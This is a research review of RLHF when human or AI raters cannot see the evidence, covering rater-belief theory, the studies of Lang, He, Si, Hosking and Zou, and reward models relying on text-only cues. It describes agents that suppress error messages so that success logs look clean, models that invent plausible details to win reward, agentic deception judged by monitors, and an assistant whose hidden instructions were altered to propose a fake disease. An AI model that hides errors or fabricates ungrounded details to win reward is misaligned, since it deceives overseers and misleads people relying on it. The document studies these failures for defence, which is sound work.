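In standard RLHF, developers wrongly assume that the rater saw everything. If they knew the rater's beliefs, they could instead look for a true return that explains the rater's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, this method determines the return only up to a constant and a set of possible changes they call the *ambiguity*. A change to the return belongs to this set if it could come from rewards for individual states and averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. If the only such change is zero, the developers can recover the true return up to the constant.

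Lang and colleagues tested training that accounts for the rater's beliefs, using a simulated rater in four cases where standard RLHF had chosen a suboptimal policy. This training found the best policy in three of them. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck.

The failure was the hidden-error case in the first row of the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, adding 100 points to success with suppression and subtracting 100 from success without it would change none of the rater's choices. A learner that settled on these values would suppress errors. Small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return if there is no such ambiguity. But when several returns fit the rater's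 choices, picking a poor one can lead to a worse policy than ignoring the problem.

When a blind rater grades a single explanation, their choices show how much they value "the angles are blunted" on average, over all the X-rays they consider possible. The choices don't show how much more the rater values that sentence when it is true. Without further assumptions, the same choices would fit both a rater who wants accurate descriptions and one who wants that sentence whether or not it is true.

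Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add such an assumption by supposing that people value a few general features and give each a fixed weight. In their example, an evaluator judges blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, and misses a vulnerability in one block. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback contains no information about how much they mind vulnerabilities, and is consistent even with a reward that favours vulnerabilities. Adding a block that looks identical to the first, except for a vulnerability the evaluator does notice, solves the problem because the difference between the two scores is the weight on vulnerabilities. The original mistake does no harm as long as the developers know what the evaluator believed.

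Something similar could work for rationales, since a rater who catches a few false details shows how much they mind them. However, the method also requires the developers to know which features each output really has. To penalize false details in a new rationale accordingly, someone or something must compare the rationale with the X-ray. Modelling the rater's ignorance can therefore reduce how much the rater needs to see, but the training process still needs access to the evidence.

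### Checking some of the details

Many raters could look at the evidence but have time to check only part of a rationale. As an invented illustration, suppose that each specific detail earns a reward $b$ for sounding informative. A detail the model makes up from the prior is true with probability $p$. The rater checks a fraction $k$ of details, and one found to be false costs $L$. Making up a detail is better than leaving it out as long as

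$$b - k(1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k < \frac{b}{(1-p)L}$$

With $b = 1$, $p = 0.6$ and $L = 4$, the threshold is 62.5%, so even a rater who checks three details in five leaves the model an incentive to invent.

The threshold rises steeply with the share of made-up details that happen to be true, so penalties for falsehood deter guessing least where guesses are usually right. If only 20% of made-up details were true, checking 31% of them would be enough to deter guessing. If 90% were true, the threshold would be 250%, so even checking every detail would not be enough unless the penalty were more than ten times the reward.

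If the model can see the X-ray, and details based on it are true 95% of the time, then at a checking rate of 10% such a detail scores 0.98 on average. A made-up detail scores 0.84, and leaving the detail out scores 0. Any amount of checking favours details based on the X-ray over made-up ones, but at low rates the advantage is small and smoother prose could outweigh it. Light checking may therefore encourage a model that has the X-ray to use it, while still rewarding a model without one for making details up.

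This holds only if the penalty depends on the particular X-ray. Showing raters the X-ray is not enough if developers use the raters' checks to train a reward model that receives only the question and the text. That reward model can learn at most how often such a detail is false. Its score is again some $r(q,t)$, and the safest text is whatever is most often true of patients like this one.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general condition for agents that act in several steps. A monitor reads the full record of what the agent did, and a verifier checks the monitor's accusations. Deception stops benefiting the agent once the expected penalty exceeds the advantage it gains from evaluation errors. The verifier can make errors, but they must average less than half the score it gives for a correct accusation,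 so that true accusations still score higher than false ones. Because the monitor always reads the full record, the condition does not cover a rater who runs out of time.

### Plausibility, hedging and real raters

Blind ratings can encourage a model to look at the evidence, even though the derivation seems to imply that they never can. Suppose a model uses the X-ray for half of its rationales and guesses for the rest, and the grounded rationales tend to be more specific and coherent. If blind raters score them one point higher for that reason, the formula with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the grounded share from 50% to 88%. The reward only makes the model do more often what it already did some of the time.

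This works only while specific, coherent text is a sign of grounding. If the model can also write such text without the X-ray, further training does not favor the grounded version. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and Liu, 2025) describes a similar process as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. The paper says this happens when evaluators judge a response by predicting its consequences and the response can influence those predictions. It proposes asking for feedback only after showing evaluators what happened next, or a simulation of it.

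Raters can also reward hedging. A blind rater might prefer "I can't see an X-ray" to a confident description, and that sentence would then score highest even when the model has a clear film. But a moderate reward for hedging could help a model that already hedges at the right times. Suppose it reports a missing image in 10% of cases where the image is missing and in 1% of cases where it is present. With a one-point bonus for hedging and $\beta = 0.5$, these rates rise to 45% and 7%. The model raises more false alarms, but the gap between the two rates grows from 9 points to 38, even though the rater could not tell the two situations apart.

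The theory also simplifies how people judge. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that raters do not calculate expected returns or hold beliefs about every possible course of events. They consider their model optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad as it predicts. That seems right for careless or hurried raters, but it is less clear for raters who distrust any detail they can't verify or who refuse to choose without the evidence. A refusal gives the model nothing to learn from, which may be better than training it on a confident preference.

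### What experiments should find

If the theory describes real raters, those who cannot see the evidence should score false but likely details higher than those who can, and should undervalue true reports about unusual patients. The two groups should agree most on typical cases. Crowd workers approved far more of GPT-2's rationales for contradictions when they could not see the image, which fits the first prediction. But this doesn't show that they would have chosen those rationales over grounded ones, and training on comparisons depends on such choices.

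The theory predicts that training a model on judgements from raters who cannot see the evidence will raise its scores without making it respond more appropriately when the evidence is swapped, except where grounded text happens to look better. A weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model should make any loss of grounding larger. Training on judgements from raters who can see the evidence should work better, provided the reward model is also given the evidence.

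The theory can't predict how large these effects will be. In the hidden-error example, raising the rater's suspicion from 50% to 90% made a harmful incentive harmless, and we can't derive from the theory how suspicious a real rater will be. The size of the effect also depends on how well the reference model uses images and on how much better an ungrounded rationale looks, if it looks better at all.

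## Experiments on human judges with and without the evidence

Only experiments on people can test the theory's predictions about raters. These experiments measure different things. Some measure *belief*, for example by asking judges whether the model's answer is correct. Some measure *detection* by asking judges to find errors. Others measure *preference* by asking which of two responses is better or how good a response is overall. Developers train reward models on preferences, but several of the most carefully controlled studies measure belief. The two can differ, since a patient may believe a diagnosis but prefer another explanation of it that is easier to follow.

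### Believing answers without seeing the image

He and colleagues asked people to judge a VLM's answers without seeing the images. Each participant read ten questions with LLaVA-v1.5-7B's answers and explanations, and marked each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". Half the answers were wrong, but participants did not know this. They gained 10 cents for each right judgement and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "unsure" left their bonus unchanged. A timer stopped them from responding before they had time to read the explanation.

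On questions from A-OKVQA, which combine a photograph with general knowledge, participants believed 79% of the correct answers and 61% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. When they did not choose "unsure", they were right 59% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have scored by believing every answer. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, participants believed 55% of the wrong answers. They chose "unsure" less than a tenth of the time on either set, although it carried no penalty.

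In a second study, participants judged each answer before and after reading the explanation. Across the seven groups that judged A-OKVQA questions, an average of 71% of responses were "unsure" before the explanation and 24% after it. Right judgements rose from about 17% of all responses to 46%, and wrong ones rose from 12% to 30%. The explanations were therefore informative, but they also more than doubled the number of mistakes. People who took a position were right about 60% of the time in both rounds. Only a later round counted towards the bonus, so participants may have been less careful in these two rounds than in the main study.

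These studies show that people who can't see the evidence often believe wrong answers that come with explanations. Nobody in them saw the images, so the results don't show how much seeing them would have helped. The results also don't show whether people prefer explanations that a model wrote without the evidence, because the model did receive the images, and some of its explanations of wrong answers may have been based on them but mistaken.

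### Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness

He and colleagues also tested whether displaying a score beside the explanation would help. One score was Visual Fidelity, the share of an explanation's visual details that a second model confirms from the image. Three annotators checked 210 of the yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o wrote for this score and found that 95% matched the explanation and image. GPT-4o's answers were also right about 95% of the time.

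The other score, *Contrastiveness*, measures whether an explanation rules out the alternative answers. A model first masks every mention of the answer options in the explanation and rewrites each option as a statement, such as "The photo shows noon." An entailment model then estimates how likely the masked explanation is to entail each statement. The score is the probability for the chosen answer divided by the sum for all the options:

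$$S_{\text{Contr}}(E) = \frac{P(E_{\text{masked}} \text{ entails } h_0)}{\sum_j P(E_{\text{masked}} \text{ entails } h_j)}$$

Here $h_0$ is the statement for the chosen answer and $h_j$ runs through all the statements. A VLM placed the afternoon photograph at noon, citing a clock and the shadows. The entailment probability was 0.98 for noon but also 0.72 for afternoon, because the explanation never gave the time on the clock. Its Contrastiveness was therefore only 0.57. Multiplying this by its Visual Fidelity of 0.50 gives a combined score of about 0.29.

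He and colleagues measured how well each score tracked correctness by subtracting its average for wrong answers from its average for correct ones, for three models on three benchmarks. An existing text-only score for how sensible an explanation sounds had an average difference of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score for whether the explanation adds information had a difference of 0.004. These two scores were therefore almost no help in telling whether an answer was right. The differences were 0.11 for Visual Fidelity, 0.12 for Contrastiveness and 0.16 for their product.

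Text alone may still be useful. A third existing score, which measures how strongly the explanation supports the answer, had a difference of 0.10, nearly as large as Visual Fidelity's. Contrastiveness doesn't use the image either when a question comes with answer options, and its difference on A-OKVQA was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for Visual Fidelity. A blind rater could similarly ask whether an explanation would fit another answer equally well. This would catch vague explanations, but not a specific, ungrounded one like the second X-ray rationale, which describes the typical signs of fluid and rules out the other options.

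Visual Fidelity is also an imperfect guide to correctness. When He and colleagues treated each score as the probability that the answer was right, Visual Fidelity had an average error of 0.28, the same error as the score for sounding sensible. Visual Fidelity's error was largest on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, presumably because models often described the images accurately but still answered wrongly.

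On A-OKVQA, participants who saw the product of the two scores were 70.2% accurate, compared with 59.1% for those who saw only explanations, and the share of wrong answers they believed was 15.4 points lower. But showing participants a random number also reduced the share of wrong answers they believed. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants believed, with the figures for correct answers calculated from the published rates.

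| Shown beside the explanation | Correct answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7 | 60.7 | 18.0 |
| Random number | 69.3 | 50.7 | 18.7 |
| Product of the two scores | 81.3 | 45.3 | 36.0 |

The random number made people more sceptical of every answer, so it did not improve their accuracy. About ten of the 15.4 points might therefore come from the general caution that any such number causes, though each group judged only 150 wrong answers and the ten-point drop could be partly chance. The real benefit of the combined score is the doubled difference in the last column. This matches the theoretical result that making raters more suspicious cannot replace giving them information about the case.

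Participants who saw short sentences listing which details GPT-4o had and had not confirmed were also more accurate than those who saw Visual Fidelity as a number. Their accuracy was 68.6% compared with 62.9% on A-OKVQA, and 69.1% compared with 64.7% on VizWiz.

### Judges who can see the evidence

People who have the evidence may still give an explanation too much credit. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave models greyscale versions of images and had people rate the models while looking at the colour originals. The raters did not know that some of the models' images lacked colour. The greyscale cases included only questions that a model answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations.

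The explanations sometimes named colours that the model had not received. One model placed a scene in the fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It must have guessed these colours, perhaps from the objects or the question. With explanations, average ratings of the models' ability to recognise colours rose from between 1.7 and 1.8 on a five-point scale to between 1.9 and 2.4, although Sieker and colleagues had expected explanations to expose the missing colour information. Ratings of overall competence rose from between 1.6 and 1.9 to between 1.9 and 2.2.

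Colour ratings rose more for photographs than for computer-generated scenes. This may be because a model can often guess that grass is green, whereas the colour of a computer-generated cylinder is arbitrary and raters could easily see a wrong guess.

Raters were not completely fooled, since the average ratings stayed in the lower half of the scale. They could see that the answers were wrong, so the study leaves out the case that matters most for training, in which the answer is right and only the explanation is ungrounded. The study also measured raters' beliefs about the system's abilities and never had them choose between explanations.

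Text makes it easier to vary what judges can check. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people decide whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive. One group saw only the claim, while others also received ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both. ChatGPT had the same passages when it wrote its explanations and judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table gives the percentage of people's judgements that were right when ChatGPT was right about the claim and when it was wrong.

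| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 | – |
| Claim and passages | 79 | 54 | 2.5 |
| Claim and explanation | 87 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Claim, passages and explanation | 87 | 43 | 2.7 |

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations helped people as much as the passages did and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. People accepted its verdict in 65% of these cases with the explanation alone and in 57% when they also had the passages.

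This eight-point difference is the study's closest measure of how access affects false belief, and it is not statistically significant. Each group had only 16 people, who made 320 judgements between them, and only about 70 of those involved a wrong explanation. A real benefit could easily go undetected in a sample that small. The passages also contained all the necessary sentences for only 81.5% of the claims, so even people who read everything could not always check the explanation. The result does show that people won't necessarily rely on evidence placed beside an explanation.

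Judges also caught errors differently depending on whether they had the passages. When the explanation was wrong, 41% of the people who judged correctly from the explanation alone said that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. When people had the passages, 64% of the correct judgements in these cases relied on them. Judges without the passages can catch a mistake only from the explanation itself or their own knowledge, so they would miss more errors from a better writer with the same false beliefs.

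Si and colleagues also showed some people two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. With both, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right. Debate develops the same idea by having models argue before a judge who may not have the passage.

### Evidence and expertise

Judges also need to know how to interpret the evidence. *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*, by Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital, tested this. 山下 (2026) reported the study for the Japanese news site ITmedia in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用*. The researchers changed an AI assistant's hidden instructions so that it listed an invented disease, "neurocadmiumatosis", as the most likely diagnosis. Forty-one doctors used the assistant while interpreting brain MRI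 scans, and 18 of them added the disease to their own list of possible diagnoses.

All 18 doctors who accepted the invented disease were among the 26 with six months or less of training in neuroradiology. None of the 15 with more training accepted it, though with so few doctors, the true rate for that group could be as high as about 20%. Most of the 18 accepted it tentatively. Fifteen still ranked the correct diagnosis first, and their median confidence in the invented one was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The assistant raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it.

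This experiment measured what doctors considered possible, not which explanation they preferred. It also tested a particular kind of falsehood, a disease that doesn't exist. A scan can count against a real disease but can't show that a disease is made up, so these doctors needed medical knowledge more than a better view of the evidence.

Specialists can notice when a report misdescribes a scan. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), a study of automated reports on liver MRI scans, two radiologists checked 40 AI-written reports and 60 original ones against the scans, without knowing which were which. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, compared with 95% and 100% of the originals. They described no systematic way of recognising the AI reports, so they were probably judging how well the findings matched the scans rather than the writing style. Two readers are too few to represent radiologists in general.

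### Confidence, citations and overall preference

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined preference more directly. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 responses from 1 to 5, and another checked them for ten types of error. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less.

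Misrepresentation is the closer parallel to an inaccurate rationale, because some prompts contained a news article to summarise and raters could compare the summary with it. The low weight suggests that raters who have the evidence may not strongly reward agreement with it. It could also mean that they missed many of the errors, or that many were minor.

As an attention check, the researchers included responses that the same model had written for a different prompt, and raters gave these the lower score more than 97% of the time. An ungrounded rationale is much harder to catch because it fits the question. Raters also showed a halo effect. They marked more factual errors in the misplaced responses, even though moving a response to another prompt doesn't change its facts. So even when raters score accuracy separately, their general impression may still affect that score.

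In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make responses more assertive or more cautious, and checked a subset for errors themselves. Crowd workers detected fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality ratings (0.68), although good responses may simply sound more assertive. Since VLMs often describe missing images without any sign of doubt, a bias towards assertiveness would favour mirages over responses that admit uncertainty, but not over grounded explanations that sound equally confident.

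Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models' training also differed in other ways.

In ordinary use, people also favor answers that show signs of evidence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared two anonymous answers, mostly from models that could search the web. In a Bradley-Terry model that included features of the answers, people tended to choose longer answers and answers with more citations.

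For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations predicted votes about as well as supporting ones, with Bradley-Terry coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 respectively. One additional unit of either, on the researchers' normalised scale, would turn an even choice into a 57% preference.

An irrelevant citation resembles an ungrounded rationale, since both present a claim as if evidence supported it. But Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that people liked, and the claims may have been true. The dataset includes the votes and conversations, but its description mentions no record of whether users opened the cited pages. If most did not, they were effectively rating without the evidence, even though it was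 available to them.

### What a direct test would compare

These studies differ in what judges could see and what they were asked to do. The last column of the table shows to what extent the text they judged was not based on the evidence.

| Study | Evidence judges had | Task | Text written without the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | None | Believe or reject an answer | No |
| Sieker and colleagues | Colour image | Rate the system's abilities | Partly, since colour was missing |
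| Si and colleagues | None, passages or both | Believe or reject a claim | No |
| Le Guellec and colleagues | MRI scan | List possible diagnoses | The disease was invented |
| *MRI2Rep* | MRI scan | Accept or reject a report | No |
| Hosking and colleagues | The prompt | Rate quality and find errors | No |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Links to sources | Choose between answers | Some citations were irrelevant |
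| Marasović and colleagues | None or the image | Approve or reject a rationale | Some rationales |

Marasović and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they varied both whether the model had information about the image and whether workers could see it. But workers judged rationales one at a time, and the rationales may have differed in style as well as grounding.

In a direct test, people would choose between two rationales for the same answer, one written with the evidence and one without it. No study in the table did this while also varying what raters could see, although one outside it may have.

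The experiment could first have one VLM answer each question twice, once with the image and once without. The researchers would keep the pairs whose answers match, then run a swap test on the rationale written with the image. If that rationale fails, both rationales are ungrounded and the pair belongs in a separate analysis.

Next, the researchers would match the rationales on length, confidence and number of specific details. People with the image and the necessary expertise would check each detail to separate ungrounded rationales that happen to be accurate from those that contain false statements.

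If grounded rationales are naturally more specific, matching the pairs on specificity removes a cue that blind raters could have used. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with unedited pairs to see what a reward model would learn from people's choices in practice. The matched pairs would still show whether people respond to grounding when other differences are small.

The researchers would then assign raters at random to three groups. Blind raters would see only the question and the two rationales. Sighted raters would also see the image. A third group, paid a fixed amount per task, could open the image but would have to wait 30 seconds for it. This would imitate commercial rating, where workers may not have time to check. Everyone would choose the better rationale before answering any questions about errors, since those questions might prompt them to check more carefully than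 usual.

When the ungrounded rationale contains false details, raters who see the evidence should usually choose the grounded one. Raters who don't see it might split evenly or prefer the ungrounded one. The theory predicts that they will prefer the ungrounded one when the false details are typical and the true ones are unusual. The results for the group that must wait would show how much seeing the evidence still protects raters from choosing the ungrounded rationale under time pressure.

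When the ungrounded rationale is accurate, even raters who see the image may choose each rationale about equally often, since both are true of the image. Among the unedited pairs, raters who don't see the image might choose the grounded rationale more than half the time. That would be good evidence against the worry that human feedback rewards ungrounded rationales, at least for the models and questions tested.

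### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose that raters who must wait for the image choose the grounded rationale half the time, and blind raters choose it 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6\,]}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

judgements. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen error risk and chance of detection.

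This formula assumes that all the judgements are independent, but each rater would judge several pairs, and some raters may consistently favour one type of rationale. The *design effect* corrects for this. If each rater judges $m$ pairs and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is $\rho$, it equals

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With nine pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.4. Each group then needs about 540 judgements, or 60 raters. Three groups need 1,620 judgements, and testing accurate and inaccurate ungrounded rationales separately doubles this to 3,240. The correction would need to be larger if many raters judged the same few pairs, because one unusually persuasive rationale could then influence the result.

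The cost would be modest for everyday photographs. He and colleagues paid an average of about $3 for ten judgements in their main study, so 3,240 judgements would cost about $1,000. Paying the sighted groups for their extra time and paying people to check the rationales would add to this, and using X-rays and radiologists would cost far more.

Testing only whether blind raters depart from an even split takes fewer judgements, because researchers can compare one group with a fixed 50%. Detecting a true rate of 40% this way takes about 270 judgements after the same correction. Smaller preferences require many more judgements, with about 2,190 needed in each group to distinguish 45% from 50% between two groups.

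Such small preferences could still matter. If 540 blind judgements split evenly, the true rate of preference for the grounded rationale could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 55%. At 45%, the ungrounded rationale would have a reward advantage of 0.2. With the weak penalty from the earlier example, $\beta = 0.2$, optimisation would multiply the odds of the ungrounded rationale by about 2.7. An experiment large enough to detect a ten-point preference could therefore find no preference without ruling out a harmful effect on training.

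## Automated judges and reward models tested without the evidence

A direct experiment on how people choose between grounded and ungrounded rationales would need thousands of new judgements, but large collections of human choices between AI responses to images already exist. Developers use them to train reward models, and researchers use them to score *AI judges*, ordinary models prompted to compare or grade responses. Researchers can remove the image from either kind of system's input and count how often the system still picks the response that people preferred. If its accuracy stays well above chance, something in the text predicts what people chose.

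Testing a judge or reward model without the evidence is a partial-input baseline in which the label is a preference, so a high score doesn't prove that the raters relied on the text. They may have studied the image and picked the accurate response, which also happened to be better written. The score is also evidence about human raters only if people made the labels, and in many preference datasets a model or a program made them.

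### Reward models trained without images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets of paired responses to questions about images. They built each reward model from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and trained it once with the images and once without. They then tested both versions with and without images on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%.

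| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A reward model that never received images performed only 1.2 points worse on average than one that always had them. Training a model with images and then removing them lowered performance by 2.8 points on average. So even the models trained with images had learned to score mostly from the text.

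None of the labels behind these figures came from people choosing between two responses, so the figures don't show that human preferences are 85% predictable without the image. GPT-4V, an earlier commercial VLM, labeled VLFeedback. In POVID, the rejected response is a standard answer into which the dataset's makers injected hallucinations. Only RLHF-V involved people, who corrected the errors in a model's response, and the corrected version counts as the preferred one.

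A text-only model could therefore do well on RLHF-V by recognising traces of human editing, much as hypothesis-only classifiers recognised the habits of crowd workers. Length is one such trace. The preferred response was longer in 67.8% of the training pairs in RLHF-V and 59.8% in VLFeedback, but only 31.5% in POVID. The text-only models lost only a little accuracy when Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs for length, so the models must also have used subtler cues. In POVID, for example, the injected hallucinations often described things the question had not asked about, so a model could learn to mark down irrelevant descriptions without learning to check whether descriptions are true.

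### When the cues change

Cues like these should fail on data collected in another way. Li and colleagues tested this by scoring each reward model on the other two datasets. All of these models had images in both training and testing.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

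Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on familiar data to 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The POVID model had perfect accuracy on its own dataset but scored slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The opposite length patterns in the two datasets may explain part of that failure. The size of the training set explains little, since a model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback questions transferred almost as well as one trained on 79,000.

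To see how much of the fall came from text-only cues, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs the text-only reward model got right and the pairs it got wrong. They then compared the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the two parts. The difference, which they call *shortcut-failure degradation*, ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. As with the similar split of the SNLI test set by Gururangan and colleagues, the pairs a text-only model gets wrong may simply be harder for any model. But an average gap of about 40 points seems large to attribute to difficulty alone.

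The proposed remedy is to make the text-only model useful during training. Li and colleagues train it alongside the main reward model and give each pair of responses the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ are the losses of the two models on that pair. Suppose the main model gives the preferred response a 70% chance of winning. If the text-only model gives it 95%, the weight is 0.13. If the text-only model gives it 30%, the weight is 0.77, about six times as much. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the text alone does not settle.

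This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it slightly on familiar data, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Giving the reward model a more detailed view of the image helped much less, so the main problem was not that the models couldn't see the images clearly.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of InternVL2-8B's 64 responses to each question, and had GPT-4o grade the results. This is a mild form of optimisation, because it selects responses that the reward model scores highly without any further training. With the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, the selected responses scored 39.9 on the general benchmark MM-Vet, below the 43.4 that InternVL2-8B scored without selection. With the reweighted model, they scored 44.5. Reweighting improved the results for all three training sets on all three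 benchmarks, though sometimes by very little.

Better transfer is good evidence that the reweighted models rely less on the quirks of one dataset. But a cue in the text can hold across several datasets, so better transfer doesn't prove that the models' scores depend on the image in the right way. A swap test on the scores would show whether they do.

### Judges that favour the more informative answer

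*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) is the better source on human choices between two responses. It tested AI judges on two benchmarks of such choices. The larger, MLLM-as-a-Judge, has 7,756 pairs of answers that six VLMs of very different ability gave to questions about images. The annotators and the judges both had the image and a grading rubric.

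Zou and colleagues define the *image reliance score* as a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it, where accuracy means agreement with the human choice. The score ranged from −1.0 to 2.9 points for six judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and from 1.9 to 4.0 points on the second benchmark, VL-RewardBench. The first two columns of figures below give the accuracies behind some of the MLLM-as-a-Judge scores, in per cent.

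| Judge | With image | Without image | Human choice more informative | Human choice less informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 29.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 33.3 |

The last two columns, for judges with the image, suggest that the judges favored the more informative answer. Zou and colleagues call an answer more *informative* if it is more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed, whether or not it is true. GPT-4o decided from the text alone which answer in each pair was more informative. People who did the same for 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with it on 91% and 94% of pairs. The judges matched the human choice about four times in five when people had picked the more informative answer, and about one time in three when they had not.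 The difference between the two accuracies is the *informativeness bias*, which for GPT-4o is 85.3 − 26.3 = 59.0 points.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer said that the photograph didn't show the name, and the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly replied that the name could not be determined.

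The image had some effect. It helped more on pairs where people had chosen the less informative answer, which is where one would expect to need it. Removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points.

More informative answers are usually longer, and favoring longer answers is a well-known fault of AI judges. To separate the effects of length and informativeness, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, and kept the pairs that ended up within five words of each other. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Length therefore explains some of the bias but not most of it. Padding also makes an answer repetitive, which a judge might reasonably mark down, so some of the remaining bias could be a dislike of padding.

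### Would a human judge have the same bias?

The table also shows that human annotators on MLLM-as-a-Judge preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs. A rule that always chose the more informative answer, without considering the image or what was true, would therefore have matched the human choice about 68% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did with the image (66.45%).

A respectable score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a judge can check an answer against an image. Human choices can also be partly predicted from the text. But the judges favored the more informative answer more often than people did. The two accuracies imply that GPT-4o chose it in about 82% of all pairs, 14 points more often than the annotators.

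This study can't show whether people have the same fault to a lesser degree, because it measures bias relative to the human labels. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they treat annotators as unbiased and that their measure is zero for humans by definition. If annotators had chosen a rich but false answer over a plain and true one, the study would treat informativeness as a valid guide for that pair and credit a judge that repeated their mistake.

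Zero is also too strict a standard for a fallible judge. If two annotators each chose the more informative answer in 68% of pairs and agreed with each other in 80% of pairs, the second would match the first in 85.3% of the pairs where the first chose the more informative answer and in 68.8% of the others. The second would therefore have an informativeness bias of 16.5 points, despite choosing the more informative answer no more often than the first. GPT-4o's 59 points are far too many for ordinary disagreement alone to explain, but such disagreement is part of any judge's score on this measure.

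Zou and colleagues also corrected what they considered many mistakes by the annotators, and ran their tests on the corrected labels. They print four examples but don't say how many labels they changed. In one example, the question is how many flags are visible, and the recorded human choice is an answer that says 27. The researchers preferred the rejected answer, which says there are too many to count, because the true number was clearly much higher than 27. The original choice looks like the bias they describe in AI judges, a preference for a specific claim over an honest refusal to give one. A single example shows only that people sometimes do this, and correcting such labels removes the cases that would show how often. The 68% therefore comes from labels set partly by the annotators and partly by the researchers.

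### Correcting the answers before comparing them

In BIRCH, Zou and colleagues' remedy, the judge first rewrites both candidate answers, fixing whatever conflicts with the image and removing claims the image doesn't support. It then merges the two corrected versions into a single reference text, the *anchor*, and compares the original answers with it. In their example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a comment that the exact model cannot be confirmed.

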